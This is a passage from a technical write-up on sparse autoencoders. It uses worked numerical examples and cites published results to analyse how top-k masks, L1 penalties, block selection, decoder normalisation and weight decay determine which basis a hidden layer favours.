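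Averaged over data, the loss may not depend on the orientation, even though the mask breaks the rotational symmetry. If h is Gaussian with equal variance in every direction, rotating it doesn't change its distribution, so the average loss favors no basis. With two coordinates and k = 1, the mask keeps the larger of the two squares, which is half their sum plus half their absolute difference. For this data, the average share kept is 1/2 + 1/π, or about 82%, in every orientation.

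If the two directions are independent with variances 4 and 1, the total variance is 5. When they align with the coordinate axes, |h₁² − h₂²| averages about 3.78, so the mask keeps an average of (5 + 3.78)/2 = 4.39, or 88% of the total. At 45 degrees, the average difference falls to 8/π, about 2.55, and the mask keeps 75%.

| Rotation away from the aligned basis | Share kept, variances 1 and 1 | Share kept, variances 4 and 1 |
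|---|---|---|
| 0° | 82% | 88% |
| 10° | 82% | 86% |
| 22.5° | 82% | 82% |
| 45° | 82% | 75% |

The mask selects the principal directions here, although these data are not sparse in any basis.

These figures assume that the decoder only undoes the rotation. At 45 degrees the two coordinates are correlated, so a retrained decoder can use the surviving one to predict part of the one that the mask dropped (the best guess is about 0.4 times the survivor). The reconstruction then captures 87% of the squared length, almost as much as in the aligned basis. In the Gaussian example, the aligned basis is therefore clearly better only when we compare equivalent solutions of the unmasked network.

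The same effect is clearer with sparse features. Suppose two features lie along the two axes and only one is active at a time. If we rotate the encoder by 30 degrees, the mask still keeps neuron 1 whenever feature 1 is active, with its value scaled by cos 30°. A retrained decoder can undo the scaling and output each feature along its original axis, so it reconstructs every input. The activations before the mask are misaligned, but after the mask each feature still has its own neuron. This can't happen in Makhzani and Frey's autoencoder, where the encoder and decoder share weights, so rotating one rotates the other. For an autoencoder with separate weights, we should look for alignment after the mask.

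### What k controls

Changing k changes how much of a given activation vector the mask keeps, but the mask commutes with the same matrices for every k from 1 to d − 1. At k = d, the mask does nothing and no basis is privileged. So k does not set a strength the way the penalty weight λ does, since the L1 term fades smoothly from the objective as λ goes to zero.

In a wide layer with independent Gaussian activations of equal variance, keeping the largest 1% of the neurons preserves about 8% of the squared length. Keeping 10% preserves 44%, and keeping half preserves 93%. Rotating the layer doesn't change these shares. *Do Sparse Autoencoders Identify Reasoning Features in Language Models?* (2026) analyzes a related case where the activation has one steady component and Gaussian variation spread evenly over many other directions. A sparse selection suppresses the spread-out variation, even if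 it is part of what the researcher wants to study.

If k exceeds the number of active features, some rotations lose no information to the top-k mask. Suppose three features lie along the axes of three neurons, each input activates exactly one of them, and k = 2. Rotating the first two features in their common plane can take (5, 0, 0) to (3, 4, 0). The mask keeps both nonzero values, and the third feature stays on its own neuron, so the mask discards nothing at any angle. The L1 penalty would rise from 5λ to 7λ. With one active feature per input, the mask discards nothing under any rotation that spreads each feature over at most k neurons.

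This slack shrinks when more features are active together. If the third feature is active with a value of 1, the rotation turns (5, 0, 1) into (3, 4, 1), and a mask with k = 2 now drops the 1. The number of active sparse Gaussian features varies between inputs, so the same k can be too large for some and too small for others. With ten features and p = 0.2, an average of two are active. A mask with k = 2 keeps more entries than there are active features on 38% of inputs and drops at least one active feature on 32%.

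A variant called BatchTopK lets the number of active units vary between inputs. *Persistent Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) describes it as keeping the kB largest activations across a batch of B inputs during training, and every activation above a fixed threshold after training. The threshold also fixes the overall scale, since shrinking all activations would push some below it.

Chanin and Garriga-Alonso (2025), in *Sparse but Wrong*, tested BatchTopK on artificial data with 50 orthogonal features, of which 11 were active on average. With k set to 11, the autoencoder learned the true features. With k set to 18, it learned degenerate solutions with mixed features, though many latents were still correct. This is consistent with slack, but the experiment doesn't isolate slack as the cause. With k set to 5, every latent mixed several features.

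The mixing at 5 happens for a different reason, which is that it lowers the loss. The trained autoencoder had a mean squared error of 2.73, against 4.88 for one built from the true features with the same budget. In a smaller test with five features, of which two were active on average, the experimenters started training from the correct solution and lowered the budget from 2 to 1.8. Latents picked up components of features correlated with their own, with the same sign as the correlation.

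It also matters whether k is lowered or raised to the right value. Lowering it from 20 to 11 recovered the true features, whereas raising it from 2 left many latents wrong. Makhzani and Frey had also lowered k during training, from 100 to 15 on handwritten digits, but they did so because starting with a small k selects only a few neurons early on, and the others never receive an error signal. They also found that k changes what the neurons learn, with small local strokes at k = 100 and longer strokes at k = 40.

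### When concepts occur together

Mencattini, Montagna and Locatello (2026), in *The Rate-Distortion-Polysemanticity Tradeoff in SAEs*, prove under what conditions a top-k autoencoder reduces its error by merging concepts. They assume that concepts are orthogonal and either on or off, and that each latent writes a sum of whole concepts. The squared error is then the number of concepts that the reconstruction misses or wrongly adds.

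Their worked case has three concepts, A, B and C, but only two latents. One option is to give B and C a latent each and ignore A. Another is to use one latent for A and B together, which fires only when both are present, and one for C. Write p(AB) for the probability that exactly A and B are on, and likewise for the other combinations. The merged option has the lower error when

- k = 2: p(AB) + p(ABC) > p(B) + p(BC)
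- k = 1: p(AB) + p(ABC) > p(B)

With k = 1, separate latents can't represent B and C at the same time, so they lose the advantage given by the term p(BC). Suppose A and B occur together on 20% of inputs, B alone on 10%, B and C together on 15%, C alone on 20%, and nothing on the rest. With k = 2, separate latents have an error of 0.20 and the merged option has an error of 0.25. With k = 1, the error for separate latents rises to 0.35, while the merged option stays at 0.25. Reducing k therefore changes the best neurons from single concepts to a mixture, even though the data are the same.

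The paper also measures how many extra active latents a single-concept code needs to match the error of a merged one. For a single-concept code that never writes an absent concept or the same concept twice, the error plus the average number of active latents equals the average number of active concepts. In the example, the average number of active concepts is 1, and separate latents with k = 2 have an error of 0.20 and 0.80 active latents. The merged option with k = 1 has an error of 0.25 with 0.55 active latents, because one latent writes two concepts at once. A single-concept code would need at least 0.75 active latents to match that error. In a small training run with k = 2, three latents and four concepts, the learned directions began close to single concepts and rotated into mixtures as the error fell.

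Mencattini and colleagues argue that joint occurrence drives merging and that correlation is at best a proxy for it. Their inequalities support this within their model. But in that model a latent can write a concept only with weight 0 or 1, so the model can't produce the negative components that Chanin and Garriga-Alonso observed or show what causes them. Under both results, the lowest-loss basis under a tight mask need not be the basis of the true features.

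### Selecting whole blocks

A mask can also select groups of neurons. In *Structuring Sparsity*, Fel, Jacobs and colleagues (2026) divide the latents of a sparse autoencoder into blocks of equal size and keep the k blocks with the longest activation vectors. A block with activations (3, 4) ranks above one with (4.5, 0) because its length is 5 rather than 4.5, even though the second block contains the largest single activation.

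Rotating a block's vector within the block preserves its length, so the rotation commutes with the selection. The mask therefore privileges the subspaces that the blocks span, but no particular basis within them. Blocks of size 1 give the ordinary top-k mask, and a single block containing the whole layer privileges no directions. For 768 neurons in 256 blocks of three, rotations within the blocks have 768 degrees of freedom, compared with 294,528 for rotations of the unmasked layer and none for an ordinary mask. Fel and colleagues apply no ReLU within blocks because it would restrict each block's vector to non-negative values and so privilege the individual axes again.

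No axes within a block are special, so *Multi-Dimensional Featurizers Yield Fine-Grained Steering and Data Shaping in Robot Foundation Models* (2026) displays each block in its principal directions. *Subspace-Aware Sparse Autoencoders for Effective Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026) selects groups in the same way and adds a penalty on the product of each group's decoder and encoder. A rotation within the group cancels in this product, so the penalty doesn't privilege a basis either.

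Block selection suits features that need several numbers, such as a position on a circle. Fel and colleagues built artificial data from straight lines, circles, spheres and similar shapes. The best-matching block reconstructed 93% to 97% of the variance of a feature's contribution, compared with about 53% for a latent from an ordinary top-k autoencoder.

If k is too large, a feature can still spread out. In *A Deeper Analysis of Block-Sparse Featurizers*, Jerpelea and Ananthram (2026) used 128 such features, four of them active on each input. When they raised k from 4 to 8, every feature split across several blocks. The slack argument predicts that this can happen, since four features can occupy two blocks each without exceeding the limit. But some features split even at k = 4, and they say they don't fully understand why.

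### Which layer a sparse autoencoder privileges

A sparse autoencoder maps a model's layer to a layer of latents, and its top-k mask acts only on the latents. Let E be its encoder and D its decoder. If we rotate the model's layer by a matrix M, the encoder EMᵀ produces the same latents as before. The decoder MD rotates the reconstruction to match, so the error is also unchanged. The mask therefore privileges a basis in the latent layer but gives the model's own neurons no special role.

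The columns of D are directions in the model's layer, but they come from the data and need not line up with the layer's neurons. There are usually too many columns to form a basis. *Beyond the Hard Budget* (2026), for example, applies top-k autoencoders to a frozen vision model and uses far more latents than the layer has dimensions.

With so many latents, their directions can't all be at right angles, so a mask can rank them wrongly. *On the Limits of Sparse Autoencoders* (Cui, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) gives an example with three features of sizes 0.5, 1.0 and 0.8 in a two-dimensional layer. The second and third point in opposite directions and mostly cancel, so the latents receive 0.5, 0.2 and −0.2. A top-1 mask then keeps the first feature, although the second is the largest. The paper counts features as recovered even if the latents are in a different order, and reordering is also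 the change that a mask on raw values allows. Its guarantee of recovery holds only when the features are so sparse that almost every input contains at most one.

Makhzani and Frey had proved a condition under which the k largest activations belong to the k active features. Let the decoder columns have length 1, and let μ be the largest absolute inner product between any two of them. The condition is that kμ is at most half the ratio of the smallest active feature to the largest. For two active features with values 3 and 2, this requires μ to be at most 1/6. In Cui and colleagues' example, μ is 1 because two of the directions are exact opposites.

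## Fixing the scale of a linear layer so that the penalty cannot be evaded

When we compared bases under an L1 penalty, we rotated the hidden layer and kept the lengths of its activation vectors fixed. Training a linear network does not keep them fixed. Multiplying the encoder by a small number s and dividing the decoder by s leaves the output unchanged but multiplies the L1 penalty by s, so the difference in penalty between two bases also shrinks by a factor of s. With s = 0.01, the input (5, 0) in the two-neuron example has a penalty of 0.05λ in the original basis and 0.07λ in the rotated one. The difference drops from 2λ to 0.02λ, and it goes to zero as s does.

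The training objective therefore has no minimum, unless a zero output is already optimal for the task. The objective can get arbitrarily close to the lowest possible task loss, but it could equal that loss only if all activations were zero, which would make the output zero too. It approaches the same limit in every basis, so the penalty doesn't favor any of them.

The activations of different neurons can also shrink by different factors. *Sparse Autoencoders for Mechanistic Interpretability in NLP* (2026) writes this as Dⱼzⱼ = (cDⱼ)(zⱼ/c), where zⱼ is the activation of neuron j and Dⱼ is its decoder column, the weights through which the neuron affects the output. The same rescaling works in a layer with a ReLU if c is positive.

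Under plain gradient descent, this rescaling happens slowly. For each neuron, the task loss changes the squared lengths of the encoder row and the decoder column at the same rate, whereas the L1 penalty shrinks only the row. The column's squared length minus the row's therefore grows at a rate of 2λ times the neuron's mean absolute activation. Once the output has settled, that activation is inversely proportional to the column's length, so the length grows roughly as the cube root of training time. If the mean absolute activation times the column's length is 1 and λ = 0.1, the column reaches length 10 after about 3,300 units of time, or 330,000 steps at a learning rate of 0.01. Reaching length 100 takes a thousand times as long. A run that stops earlier still has a noticeable penalty and may seem to have selected a basis, although the objective has no minimum.

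### Allowing only rotations

We can fix the scale by requiring an orthonormal decoder, whose columns have length 1 and are at right angles to each other. The output then has the same length as h, so shrinking the activations would change the output. The layer can have no more neurons than outputs, but with d neurons it can still compute any linear function that a d-neuron bottleneck allows. If W₂ and W₂A⁻¹ are both orthonormal, A must be a rotation, so the hidden layer can only be rotated, as in our earlier comparisons.

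An orthonormal decoder also makes the reconstruction error easy to analyze. *Do Sparse Autoencoders Identify Reasoning Features in Language Models?* splits the squared error into one term per neuron and a remainder that does not depend on the activations, so if we could choose the activations freely, we could find the best value for each neuron separately.

Requiring the decoder's columns to be at right angles can raise the L1 penalty. Suppose the required outputs have length 1 and lie, equally often, along one of two directions 60 degrees apart. An orthonormal decoder can put one column along the first direction, but the second output then needs both neurons, with activations 0.5 and 0.87. The average penalty is 1.18λ, and no rotation does better. With a unit-length column along each direction, it would be λ.

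### Giving every column unit length

A looser rule requires each decoder column to have length 1 but lets the angles between columns vary. This is enough to prevent the evasion. The output is a sum of columns weighted by activations, so its length can't exceed the sum of the absolute activations. The L1 penalty for an output of length 5 is therefore at least 5λ in every basis.

Unit-length columns leave twice as much freedom as rotations do. A general change of basis has d² free numbers, and fixing the column lengths removes d of them, which leaves d(d − 1). For 768 neurons, that makes 589,056 degrees of freedom, compared with 294,528 for rotations. The penalty must therefore also select the angles between the columns. (An ordinary rotation usually changes the column lengths, as when the decoder (2, 1) became (0.4, 2.2), so we have to rescale the neurons afterwards.)

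We can get the same result without constraining the columns by multiplying each activation by the length of its column in the penalty:

λ · average of (|h₁|‖c₁‖ + … + |h_d|‖c_d‖),

where cᵢ is the decoder column of neuron i. Shrinking an activation now lengthens its column by the same factor, so the product stays the same. We can turn any solution into one with unit columns by dividing each column by its length and multiplying the matching encoder row by it. This changes neither the output nor the weighted penalty. The weighted version leaves the individual scales undetermined, but they no longer affect the cost.

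The choice of rule can change which basis the penalty favors. In the two-neuron example, the plain penalty favors the original basis for the input (5, 0). The weighted penalty is λ(5·2) = 10λ in the original basis and λ(3·0.4 + 4·2.2) = 10λ in the rotated one, so it favors neither. This network has only one output, and each neuron's contribution to it can be positive or negative. When all the contributions have the same sign, the weighted penalty equals λ times the size of the output, regardless of how much each neuron contributes.

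### Putting weight decay on the decoder

L2 weight decay adds μ times the sum of squared decoder weights to the training cost. Unlike a constraint, it lets the columns grow, but at a price. (Decay on the encoder alone would not help, because shrinking the activations shrinks the encoder weights too.)

To find the best scale for one neuron, let A be its mean absolute activation and B the squared length of its decoder column. Multiplying the activation by s and dividing the column by s gives a cost of

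λsA + μB/s².

The derivative is zero when λA = 2μB/s³, so the best scale is s = (2μB/(λA))^(1/3). At this scale the decay term is half as large as the activity term, and the total cost is

1.89 · λ^(2/3) · μ^(1/3) · (A√B)^(2/3),

where 1.89 stands for 3/2^(2/3). With A = 5, B = 1, λ = 0.1 and μ = 0.001, for example, the activation shrinks to 16% of its original size and the column becomes 6.3 times as long. The cost falls from 0.501 to 0.119, but it can't go lower. If we make μ a thousand times smaller, the minimum falls to a tenth, so the evasion returns gradually as the decay weakens.

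A√B is the average size of the neuron's contribution to the output, and rescaling the neuron doesn't change it. With unit columns, the penalty is λ times this contribution, whereas with weight decay it is proportional to the contribution's two-thirds power. The table applies both rules to the two-neuron example, treating each input as the whole data set and leaving out the factors that depend only on λ and μ.

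| Input | Network | Plain L1 | Weighted by column length | Two-thirds power, summed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (5, 0) | original | 5 | 10 | 4.64 |
| (5, 0) | rotated | 7 | 10 | 5.39 |
| (4, 3) | original | 7 | 11 | 6.08 |
| (4, 3) | rotated | 5 | 11 | 4.95 |

Because the two-thirds power is concave, each further unit of contribution adds less to the penalty than the one before, so the penalty is lower when the activity is concentrated in few neurons. Leaving out the common factor, two neurons that contribute 1 each have a total penalty of 2, while one neuron that contributes 2 has a penalty of 1.59. Splitting a neuron into k equal copies multiplies its penalty by k^(1/3), or 1.26 for two copies. With unit columns, such a split leaves the L1 penalty unchanged, so decoder decay removes an ambiguity that the L1 penalty leaves open in a wide layer.

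The penalty curve is infinitely steep at zero. A contribution of 0.001 incurs a penalty of 0.01, ten times its own size. If switching on an inactive neuron lowers the task loss only in proportion to its contribution, a small enough first step always adds more penalty than it removes task loss, so the neuron stays off.

The two-thirds power applies to each neuron's average over the data, not to its activation on each input. It therefore favors concentrating activation in a few neurons across the data, which isn't the same as having few neurons active on each input. Suppose a two-neuron layer has the identity matrix as its decoder, and its activations are (1, 1) on 48% of inputs, (√2, 0) on 26%, and (0, √2) on 26%.

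| Basis | Mean contributions | Sum | Two-thirds powers, summed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.848 and 0.848 | 1.695 | 1.791 |
| Rotated by 45° | 1.199 and 0.520 | 1.719 | 1.775 |

Constraining the columns to unit norm favors the original basis, where more than half of the inputs activate a single neuron, while weight decay favors the rotated basis, where one neuron is active on every input and contributes most of the output. The data and the L1 penalty are the same in both cases, so anyone claiming that L1 selects a particular basis has to specify how the scale was fixed.

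### Why weight decay alone leaves every rotation free

L2 weight decay on both layers fixes the scale even without an L1 penalty. *On the Interplay of Priors and Overparametrization in Bayesian Neural Network Posteriors* (Kobialka, Kolb and colleagues, 2026) analyzes a network with one input, one output and linear hidden neurons. A neuron with encoder weight w₁ and decoder weight w₂ contributes w₁w₂x to the output. Half the sum of the squared weights is at least |w₁w₂|, with equality only when the two weights have the same absolute value. Rescaling the neuron away from this balance therefore increases the L2 penalty.

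With more neurons, the scale is still fixed, but each neuron's share of the output is not. Suppose the output should be 4x. One neuron can compute it with both weights equal to 2, or two neurons can each compute half of it, with all four weights equal to √2. Half the sum of squared weights is 4 in both cases. We can rotate continuously from one solution to the other without changing this value, because a rotation preserves the sum of squared weights in each layer.

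The same freedom remains in larger networks. The singular value decomposition describes any linear map by pairs of input and output directions, each with a strength called a singular value. In the minimum-norm solutions of Braun and colleagues, each layer has the square roots of the whole map's singular values, and the solutions are determined only up to a rotation. Without the minimum-norm condition, the hidden layer has far more freedom. In a task that places items in a hierarchy, Braun and colleagues arranged the items' hidden activations in the shape of an elephant without changing the outputs. *A mathematical theory of semantic development in deep neural networks* (2018) finds that linear networks trained from small random weights also reach minimum-norm solutions, so small starting weights can fix the scale without an explicit penalty. These solutions can also differ by any rotation.

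Weight decay does not favor any rotated basis among minimum-norm solutions, even though it can behave like an L1 penalty. *Symmetry Induces Structure and Constraint of Learning* (Ziyin, 2024) shows that weight decay favors sparse solutions when we can rescale weights without changing the loss. In a linear layer, scaling a neuron to minimize its weight decay makes its penalty proportional to the length of its encoder row times the length of its decoder column, which resembles a separate L1 penalty on each neuron. But in a minimum-norm solution these products add up to the sum of the singular values, which is the same in every rotated basis.

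Weight decay therefore removes directions rather than individual neurons. Ziyin finds that rotational symmetry leads to low-rank solutions, which use few directions in the hidden layer. Ladewig and colleagues show that a linear network loses singular directions one by one as the decay gets stronger. A layer can keep only a few directions and still spread each one across all its neurons.

### Decoder normalization in practice

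Dictionary learning, also called sparse coding, has the same problem with scale. *Improved Training of Sparse Coding Variational Autoencoder via Weight Normalization* (2021) limits the dictionary's columns to at most length 1 in its objective, and resets them to exactly length 1 after each update. An upper limit is enough because a shorter column would need larger activations, which would increase the penalty. The paper's own reason for the limit is to keep a few columns with large weights from dominating the reconstruction. SparseNet, an earlier sparse coding algorithm, adapts the column lengths during training. *Sparse models for Computer Vision* (2017) explains that algorithms of this kind are unstable without such a control.

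Many sparse autoencoders also use unit-length columns. *Improving Dictionary Learning with Gated Sparse Autoencoders* (Rajamanoharan, Conmy and colleagues, 2024) adopts them explicitly to prevent evasion of the penalty. *PhysSAE* (2026), which applies sparse autoencoders to networks that solve physics equations, resets the column lengths after each gradient step. *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces* (2026) also removes the part of the gradient parallel to each column, so that the step turns the column without changing its length to first order.

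Anthropic's interpretability team switched from fixing the autoencoder's columns at unit length to using an L1 penalty that multiplies each activation by its column's length. In *Circuits Updates* (2024), the team calls this probably the most important change to its earlier training method, though it had not tested every change separately. After training, the team rescales the autoencoder to have unit columns, which leaves its predictions unchanged. *Circuits Updates* (2025) replaces the L1 penalty with one that levels off for large values, but still multiplies each activation by its column's length.

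The scale of the data also matters. Doubling all the inputs and targets quadruples the squared error but only doubles the L1 penalty, so the same λ has half the effect. Anthropic therefore rescales each data set so that its vectors have a standard average length, which makes penalty weights comparable between models of different sizes.

Neither of Anthropic's setups uses weight decay. Jedryszek and Crook (2026), in *Stable and Steerable Sparse Autoencoders with Weight Regularization*, added it to both layers. They point out that when the decoder's columns have unit norm, the decoder's penalty is constant, so only the encoder's penalty has an effect. In their top-k autoencoders for a small language model, decay raised the share of active features that matched across three random starts from under 2% to about 35%. It also removed most of the latents, leaving 1,699 of 16,384 in one case. They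 suspect much of the benefit comes from having fewer latents, but they did not test this by training an equally small autoencoder without decay. The result is therefore weak evidence that decay itself makes the basis better determined.

### Rescaling under a top-k mask

A top-k mask has no activity penalty to evade. Scaling all the activations by the same positive factor doesn't change which neurons the mask keeps, so if the decoder undoes the scaling, the output and the loss stay the same.

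Rescaling a single neuron can change which neurons top-k selection keeps. Suppose the decoder is orthonormal, k = 1 and h = (3, 2). The mask keeps the first neuron, and the squared error is 4. If we double the second activation and halve its decoder column, the unmasked output stays the same, but the activations are now (3, 4). The mask now keeps the second neuron, and the squared error rises to 9.

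Unit-length columns prevent this, and so does ranking the neurons by activation times column length. In the example, that ranking compares 3 with 2 both before and after the rescaling. *Llama Scope* (He, Shu and colleagues, 2024) used it for 256 autoencoders trained on the language model Llama-3.1-8B and rescaled the columns to unit length afterwards. The paper describes unit columns in top-k autoencoders as a safeguard against shrinking activations and growing columns. But shrinking all the activations together has no benefit under top-k selection, so the better reason for unit columns is that unequal lengths distort a ranking by activation alone. *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders* (2024) calls normalization necessary with an L1 penalty but optional with top-k, where it still slightly lowered the reconstruction error.

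When a latent contributes to several outputs, its column has several parts, and the column's length can be measured in more than one way. In *Cross-Layer TopK*, Zhuo, Zhang and colleagues (2026) train latents that each contribute to several layers of a language model, and they join the parts into one vector and use its length. *Overcoming Sparsity Artifacts in Crosscoders to Interpret Chat-Tuning* (2025) compares two language models with a shared set of latents and adds the lengths of the two parts. For parts of lengths 3 and 4, the joined length is 5 and the sum is 7, whereas a latent with a single part of length 5 gets 5 either way. Adding the lengths therefore ranks latents that contribute to both models higher than the joined length does. The researchers also tried the joined length, but this did not find more of the latents specific to one model that they were looking for.

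## Working out which basis L1 selects in a purely linear network

Once a rule fixes the layer's scale, an L1 penalty can select a basis in a purely linear network, but only if the data distinguish one basis from another. We can find that basis by calculation. Since all equivalent solutions have the same task loss, we only need to look for the one with the lowest average L1 norm. The penalty weight λ then affects the size of the differences but not which basis wins. (A penalty can also change the function itself, and it does so more as λ grows.)

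### Gaussian data

Suppose the output has to carry two independent Gaussian features with variances 4 and 1, along perpendicular directions. If the decoder is orthonormal, we can only rotate the hidden layer. A normal variable with mean zero and standard deviation σ has an average absolute value of σ√(2/π), or about 0.798σ. The average L1 penalty on Gaussian activations is therefore √(2/π) times the sum of the neurons' standard deviations.

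With one feature per neuron, the cost is 2 + 1 = 3. Rotating by θ gives the neurons variances 4cos²θ + sin²θ and 4sin²θ + cos²θ. At 45 degrees both are 2.5, and the cost is 2 · 1.581 = 3.162, about 5% more. The total variance is 5 in every basis, but the sum of the square roots is lowest when the two variances are as unequal as possible.

The same holds for any number of neurons, by an argument that goes back to Issai Schur's work on the diagonal of a symmetric matrix. Let σ₁², …, σ_d² be the variances along the principal directions of the data. After a rotation Q, neuron i has variance Qᵢ₁²σ₁² + … + Qᵢ_d²σ_d². The squared entries in each row of Q add up to 1, so this is a weighted average. The square root of a weighted average is at least the weighted average of the square roots, so neuron i has a standard deviation of at least Qᵢ₁²σ₁ + … + Qᵢ_d²σ_d. The squared entries in each column of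 Q also add up to 1, so the standard deviations of all the neurons add up to at least σ₁ + … + σ_d.

A basis reaches this minimum only if no neuron mixes directions with different variances. If all the variances differ, L1 selects the principal axes, as the top-k mask did for variances 4 and 1. If two variances are equal, those two directions can rotate freely within their plane. If all of them are equal, rotating the data doesn't change their distribution, so every rotated basis has the same penalty. This is true for any penalty formula and any rule for fixing the scale.

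The penalty is only slightly lower at these principal axes than at nearby rotations. In the example, its value after a small rotation of θ radians is about 3 + 0.75θ². At 10 degrees it is 3.02, less than 1% above the minimum. The increase is quadratic because Gaussian activations are almost never exactly zero, so averaging over them smooths out the corner in the absolute value.

### Decoders with slanted columns

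The result changes if the decoder columns must have length 1 but need not be at right angles. The decoder with columns (0.816, 0.577) and (0.816, −0.577) gives each neuron a standard deviation of 1.5. These sum to 3, the same total as for the principal axes, so the L1 penalty is equal for both decoders, although each neuron now mixes both features.

To see why, write the output as y = Rg, where g contains independent standard normal variables and R is the diagonal matrix with entries 2 and 1. Let cᵢ be the decoder column of neuron i, and let rᵢ be the vector of weights that produces its activation from g, so that hᵢ = rᵢᵀg and the standard deviation of hᵢ is the length of rᵢ. The decoder has to reproduce y, so R = c₁r₁ᵀ + c₂r₂ᵀ. Taking the sum of the diagonal entries on both sides gives

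3 = c₁ᵀr₁ + c₂ᵀr₂ ≤ ‖r₁‖ + ‖r₂‖,

because each cᵢ has length 1. No decoder with unit columns can therefore cost less than 3. In general the lower bound is the sum of the singular values of R, which is called the nuclear norm.

The two sides are equal whenever each rᵢ is a positive multiple of cᵢ, and a continuous family of decoders satisfies this. If the first column is (cos α, sin α), for any α, the matching second column points along (2 sin α, −cos α). Setting α = 0 gives the principal axes, and α = 35.3 degrees gives the slanted pair above. With d neurons, unit-length columns have d(d − 1) degrees of freedom. The penalty removes half of these, so the tied solutions have d(d − 1)/2, as many as a layer that can rotate freely with no penalty.

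Weight decay on the decoder breaks this tie. As we saw, it makes the penalty proportional to the sum of the two-thirds powers of the neurons' average contributions to the output. The table leaves out the common factors.

| Decoder columns | Standard deviations with unit columns | Sum | Two-thirds powers, summed |
|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 0) and (0, 1) | 2 and 1 | 3 | 2.587 |
| (0.707, 0.707) and (0.894, −0.447) | 1.333 and 1.667 | 3 | 2.617 |
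| (0.816, 0.577) and (0.816, −0.577) | 1.5 and 1.5 | 3 | 2.621 |
| (0.707, 0.707) and (0.707, −0.707) | 1.581 and 1.581 | 3.162 | 2.714 |

Among the tied decoders, the standard deviations are weighted averages of 2 and 1, just as the variances were for rotations. The two-thirds power is concave like the square root, so the same averaging argument shows that the principal axes have the lowest sum. A standard inequality for singular values extends this to all other decoders. So for the same Gaussian data, L1 selects the principal axes if the decoder is orthonormal or has weight decay, and selects no basis if the only constraint is that its columns have unit length. Sparse autoencoders usually use unit-length columns or the equivalent weighting by column length.

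### Sparse Gaussian features

Now suppose that two features are independent, each zero with probability 1 − p and otherwise standard normal. We start again with an orthonormal decoder. With probability 2p(1 − p) exactly one feature is active, and a rotation through θ, for angles up to 90 degrees, multiplies the L1 norm by cos θ + sin θ. With probability p² both are active. The pair is then Gaussian with equal variances, so rotating it changes nothing on average. In units of √(2/π), the cost is

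2p(1 − p)(cos θ + sin θ) + 2p².

In the aligned basis this is 2p. At 45 degrees it is higher by the fraction 0.414(1 − p).

| Probability p that a feature is active | Extra cost at 45°, as a share of the aligned cost | Penalty gap at 45° |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 37% | 0.059λ |
| 0.5 | 21% | 0.165λ |
| 0.9 | 4% | 0.059λ |
| 1 | 0% | 0 |

The relative difference in penalty is largest when the features are rare. But rare features incur little penalty, so the absolute gap, which is what competes with the task loss, peaks at p = 0.5.

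Sparse features also bring back the corner at zero rotation. A small rotation θ raises the L1 penalty by a fraction of about (1 − p)|θ|. With p = 0.1, a 1-degree rotation raises it by 1.6%, roughly two hundred times the relative increase for the Gaussian features with variances 4 and 1. The linear term comes entirely from inputs on which one neuron is inactive until the rotation activates it.

With more neurons, mixing can increase the L1 penalty more. Suppose eight features are each active with probability 0.25, and we spread every feature evenly over all eight neurons, using a rotation matrix whose entries are all ±1/√8. The L1 penalty then rises by 84%.

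The lower bound from the Gaussian case shows that no unit-column decoder has a lower cost than the aligned basis. When a given set of m features is active, the output is Gaussian with equal variance in m perpendicular directions, so the cost on those inputs is at least m in every basis. The aligned basis reaches this bound for every set. Any decoder that ties with it must also reach the bound when a single feature is active, which requires a column along that feature. For perpendicular sparse Gaussian features, the aligned basis therefore has the lowest cost for every p below 1, and only signed permutations tie with it, whereas a continuous family of decoders ties when the features are never zero.

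### Features that are not at right angles

In *Local Identifiability of l₁-minimization Dictionary Learning*, Wu and Yu (2018) study noiseless data made from sparse Gaussian features, with as many features as dimensions and feature directions that need not be perpendicular. They minimize the average L1 norm of the coefficients over all dictionaries with unit-length columns, which is the same problem as choosing the hidden basis of a linear layer with unit-length decoder columns. They ask when the true feature directions are a local minimum, meaning that every small change in the columns increases this average.

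For two features we can derive their condition directly. Let v₁ and v₂ be the unit-length feature directions and μ their inner product, which is the cosine of the angle between them. Tilt the first decoder column by adding a small multiple ε of v₂ and rescaling it to length 1. If the features have values s₁ and s₂, the activations change from (s₁, s₂) to approximately

(s₁(1 + με), s₂ − εs₁).

The change in the first activation adds pμε to the average cost, again in units of √(2/π). The second neuron picks up some of feature 1. This adds p(1 − p)|ε| from the inputs on which feature 1 is active and feature 2 is not. When both are active, the effect is only of order ε² because the values are Gaussian and equally likely to have the same or opposite signs. The total change is

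p(με + (1 − p)|ε|).

It is positive for both signs of ε only if |μ| is smaller than 1 − p.

If the features are at an acute angle, pushing the columns apart shrinks the activations but also leaks signal into neurons that should be inactive. The leak outweighs the shrinkage when the features are sparse enough. At an angle of 60 degrees, where μ = 0.5, the true directions are a local minimum if p is below 0.5. Wu and Yu give an example with μ = 0.7 and p = 0.2. The two directions are only about 46 degrees apart and many data points lie off both of them, but the true directions are still a local minimum because μ is below 1 − p = 0.8.

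With more features, the leaks and the shortening involve many columns at once, and the condition needs a more complicated measure of overlap. It takes a simple form when every pair of the K features has the same inner product μ and exactly s features are active on each input. The true directions are then a local minimum if

√s · |μ| < 1 − (s − 1)/(K − 1),

and not if the inequality is reversed. For ten features, this allows any |μ| below 1 when one feature is active at a time, up to 0.45 when three are, and only up to 0.18 when six are. Wu and Yu tested these boundaries in simulations with ten features and 2,000 data points per batch. They started a standard dictionary-learning algorithm at the true directions and measured how far it moved away, and the results agreed well with the theory.

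An earlier condition by Gribonval and Schnass seemed to require nearly perpendicular features in wide layers, however sparse the data. For 100 features with equal inner products, each active with probability 0.05, that condition guarantees a local minimum only up to μ = 0.095, while Wu and Yu's guarantee extends to about 0.39. The number of active features matters much more than the width of the layer. Wu and Yu's results also hold with high probability for finite data, if the number of data points is at least proportional to K log K. Sparser features need more data because each one appears less often.

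Wu and Yu classify p = 1, where every feature is always active, as not identifiable. Our calculations show that this covers two situations. If the features are perpendicular, the true basis has the lowest L1 penalty, but so does every rotation of it. If the features are not perpendicular, the nuclear norm is below the penalty for the true basis, so other bases have a strictly lower penalty.

Wu and Yu leave open whether their conditions for a local minimum also guarantee a global one, though they note that earlier experiments in two dimensions suggested they do. We can answer this for perpendicular features using our lower bound, but only because the active values are Gaussian.

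### Features with values of plus or minus 1

Two independent features now take fixed nonzero values instead of Gaussian ones. Each is 0 with probability 1 − p and otherwise 1 or −1 with equal probability. The decoder is orthonormal. In the aligned basis, the expected L1 norm of the hidden activations is 2p, this time in ordinary units.

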